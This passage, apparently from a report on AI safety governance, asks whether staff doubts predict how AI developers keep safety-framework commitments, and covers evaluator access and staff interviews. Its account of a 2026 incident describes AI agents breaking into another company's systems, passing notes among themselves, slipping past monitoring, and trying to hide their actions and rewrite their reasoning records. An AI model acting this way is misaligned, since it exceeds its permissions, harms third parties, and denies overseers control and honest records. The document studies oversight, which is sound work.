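If a company made a typical promise, such as to apply "appropriate safeguards", an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate and a manager who thought they were fine could both quote it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that commitments open to interpretation could set a low bar for certifying a company as safe. It suggests replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, a company might write that if a model can do a certain task in a test, the company will not release it until an outside laboratory has tried to defeat its safeguards. Staff and outsiders could then agree on whether the company had kept this commitment.

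A company can also change a promise before having to keep it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below set thresholds. The new policy is in tension with that promise, but the commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so a company could argue that it hadn't crossed a threshold, or could change the threshold.

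Anthropic announced and explained its change. Small, unannounced changes are harder to notice, and *Silent Revision* (2026) attempts to measure them across frontier developers. An employee who read the framework when she joined may be relying on a sentence that has since been removed. She might even accuse her company of breaking a promise it had quietly withdrawn. Dated copies of every version would settle whether the promise was still in force.

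Finally, a company can do exactly what it promised and still fail to prevent the danger. The table compares these outcomes and the doubts each would support.

| What happened to the promise | Example | The doubt it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke it | Eight Seoul signatories published no framework | The company never meant it, or gave it low priority |
| The company rewrote it | Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause | The company will not keep a promise that becomes too expensive |
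| The company kept it, but it was too weak | Safeguards that protect customers but are off during internal tests | The company means well but lacks adequate controls |

### Has anyone compared staff belief with compliance?

No published study of multiple AI developers appears to have compared what staff believe with how well their companies keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues had no data on staff opinion, and AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies.

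There are also too few companies for a simple comparison. With the six in AIWI's survey, the correlation between belief and compliance would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, the same threshold as for the six departments in Cooper and Phillips's study of a packaging plant. With all 16 companies in the White House study, it would have to exceed about 0.50. Even that is a lot to expect, since belief and compliance are both hard to measure and several of the 16 don't build frontier models.

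Comparing individual promises would be better. If six developers had each made ten promises with deadlines, researchers could ask a random sample of staff at each company how likely it was to keep each promise, then record which ones it kept. That would give 60 outcomes instead of six, though promises from the same company wouldn't be fully independent. Staff would also answer before the outcomes were known, so hindsight couldn't affect their answers.

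### What did the Hugging Face break-in reveal?

Without such a study, the best comparison comes from a single event. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, hundreds of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) worked together to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Months earlier, two employees had reportedly warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

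OpenAI's own records later supported the two employees' warning. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the company's report on the incident showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The agents had also been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. Nobody outside OpenAI could have judged the warning in the spring, because the company held all the relevant evidence.

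One accurate warning doesn't show that staff are usually right. Journalists and members of Congress looked for earlier warnings because there had been a break-in, and nobody has counted the warnings that weren't followed by an incident. The same caution applies to refineries, where some workforces were worried but no explosion followed.

The investigation also helps explain why outsiders can misjudge a company from its published tests. OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies during testing. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that the evaluations developers publish may not represent how they use their models. Chan had just written a paper with OpenAI's chief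 scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, so he isn't a hostile critic.

It is harder to tell whether anyone broke a promise, because vague frameworks leave unclear what a company promised. If it promised only to protect the public from misuse of its released models, it could switch safeguards off internally without breaking its word, and the promise was too narrow. If it also promised to monitor models inside the company, monitoring that misses a break-in looks much worse.

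The break-in can't confirm doubts that it caused, either. Jacob Coxon said that incidents like this one had increased his worries before he left Anthropic. According to the New York Times report, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss the break-in, and many agreed that companies were building AI too quickly. It was reasonable for these people to react to the evidence, but only doubts that staff expressed before July count as predictions. "Pacing the Frontier" dates from the same month as the break-in, so some people may have signed it in response.

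Investigators had trouble reading the records even when they had them. Chan called the AI tools they used to review the agents' activity "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning said the agents had tried to hide what they had done and change the written record of their reasoning. Internal records therefore can't replace the people who work with these systems and know what normal behaviour looks like. An engineer who has watched a model for months may see a warning sign in a log message that means nothing to an outsider.

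### What could the outside evaluators see?

OpenAI let METR, the nonprofit it had brought in after the break-in, carry out a limited inquiry. People inside the company argued over how limited it should be, according to the Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers later fired, worried that METR would get too little access to do the job.

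OpenAI later ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. The redactions may have been harmless, but readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph described a valuable design or an embarrassing failure. METR could reduce suspicion by publishing how many passages OpenAI removed and whether any would change METR's conclusions.

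The access Anthropic gave METR in October 2026 sounds broader. It covers office space, hardware, and internal tools and systems, though not model architectures. In principle, evaluators with this access could answer questions that surveys and public documents can't. They might look up how much computing power a safety team had asked for and received, and ask its members whether they expected the company to honour its framework.

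The Journal's account describes the outside evaluators' access to systems, tools and logs but doesn't mention formal interviews with staff at either company, so it isn't clear whether they have asked employees for their views. Evaluators who work in the same office will talk to employees, and some of what they hear will affect their conclusions. But they will mostly hear from people who sit nearby or who already like outside evaluators. The consultants at the Millstone nuclear plant, by contrast, repeatedly interviewed staff about whether they felt able to raise concerns, and published the results.

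Staff may also hold back in an interview. *Third-party compliance reviews* suggests that they may think nothing will change, want to keep a very high salary, or feel bound by an unspoken agreement among colleagues to stay silent. OpenAI staff now have a more immediate reason, since Korbak says the company cited his contacts with METR when it fired him.

An evaluator could protect the employees she interviews by choosing them at random and discussing the same subjects with each. Suppose she interviews 40 employees and reports that 12 doubted the company would delay a launch for safety. Managers might know which 40 she had met, but they couldn't infer anyone's views from the choice of interviewees or tell which 12 had expressed the doubt.
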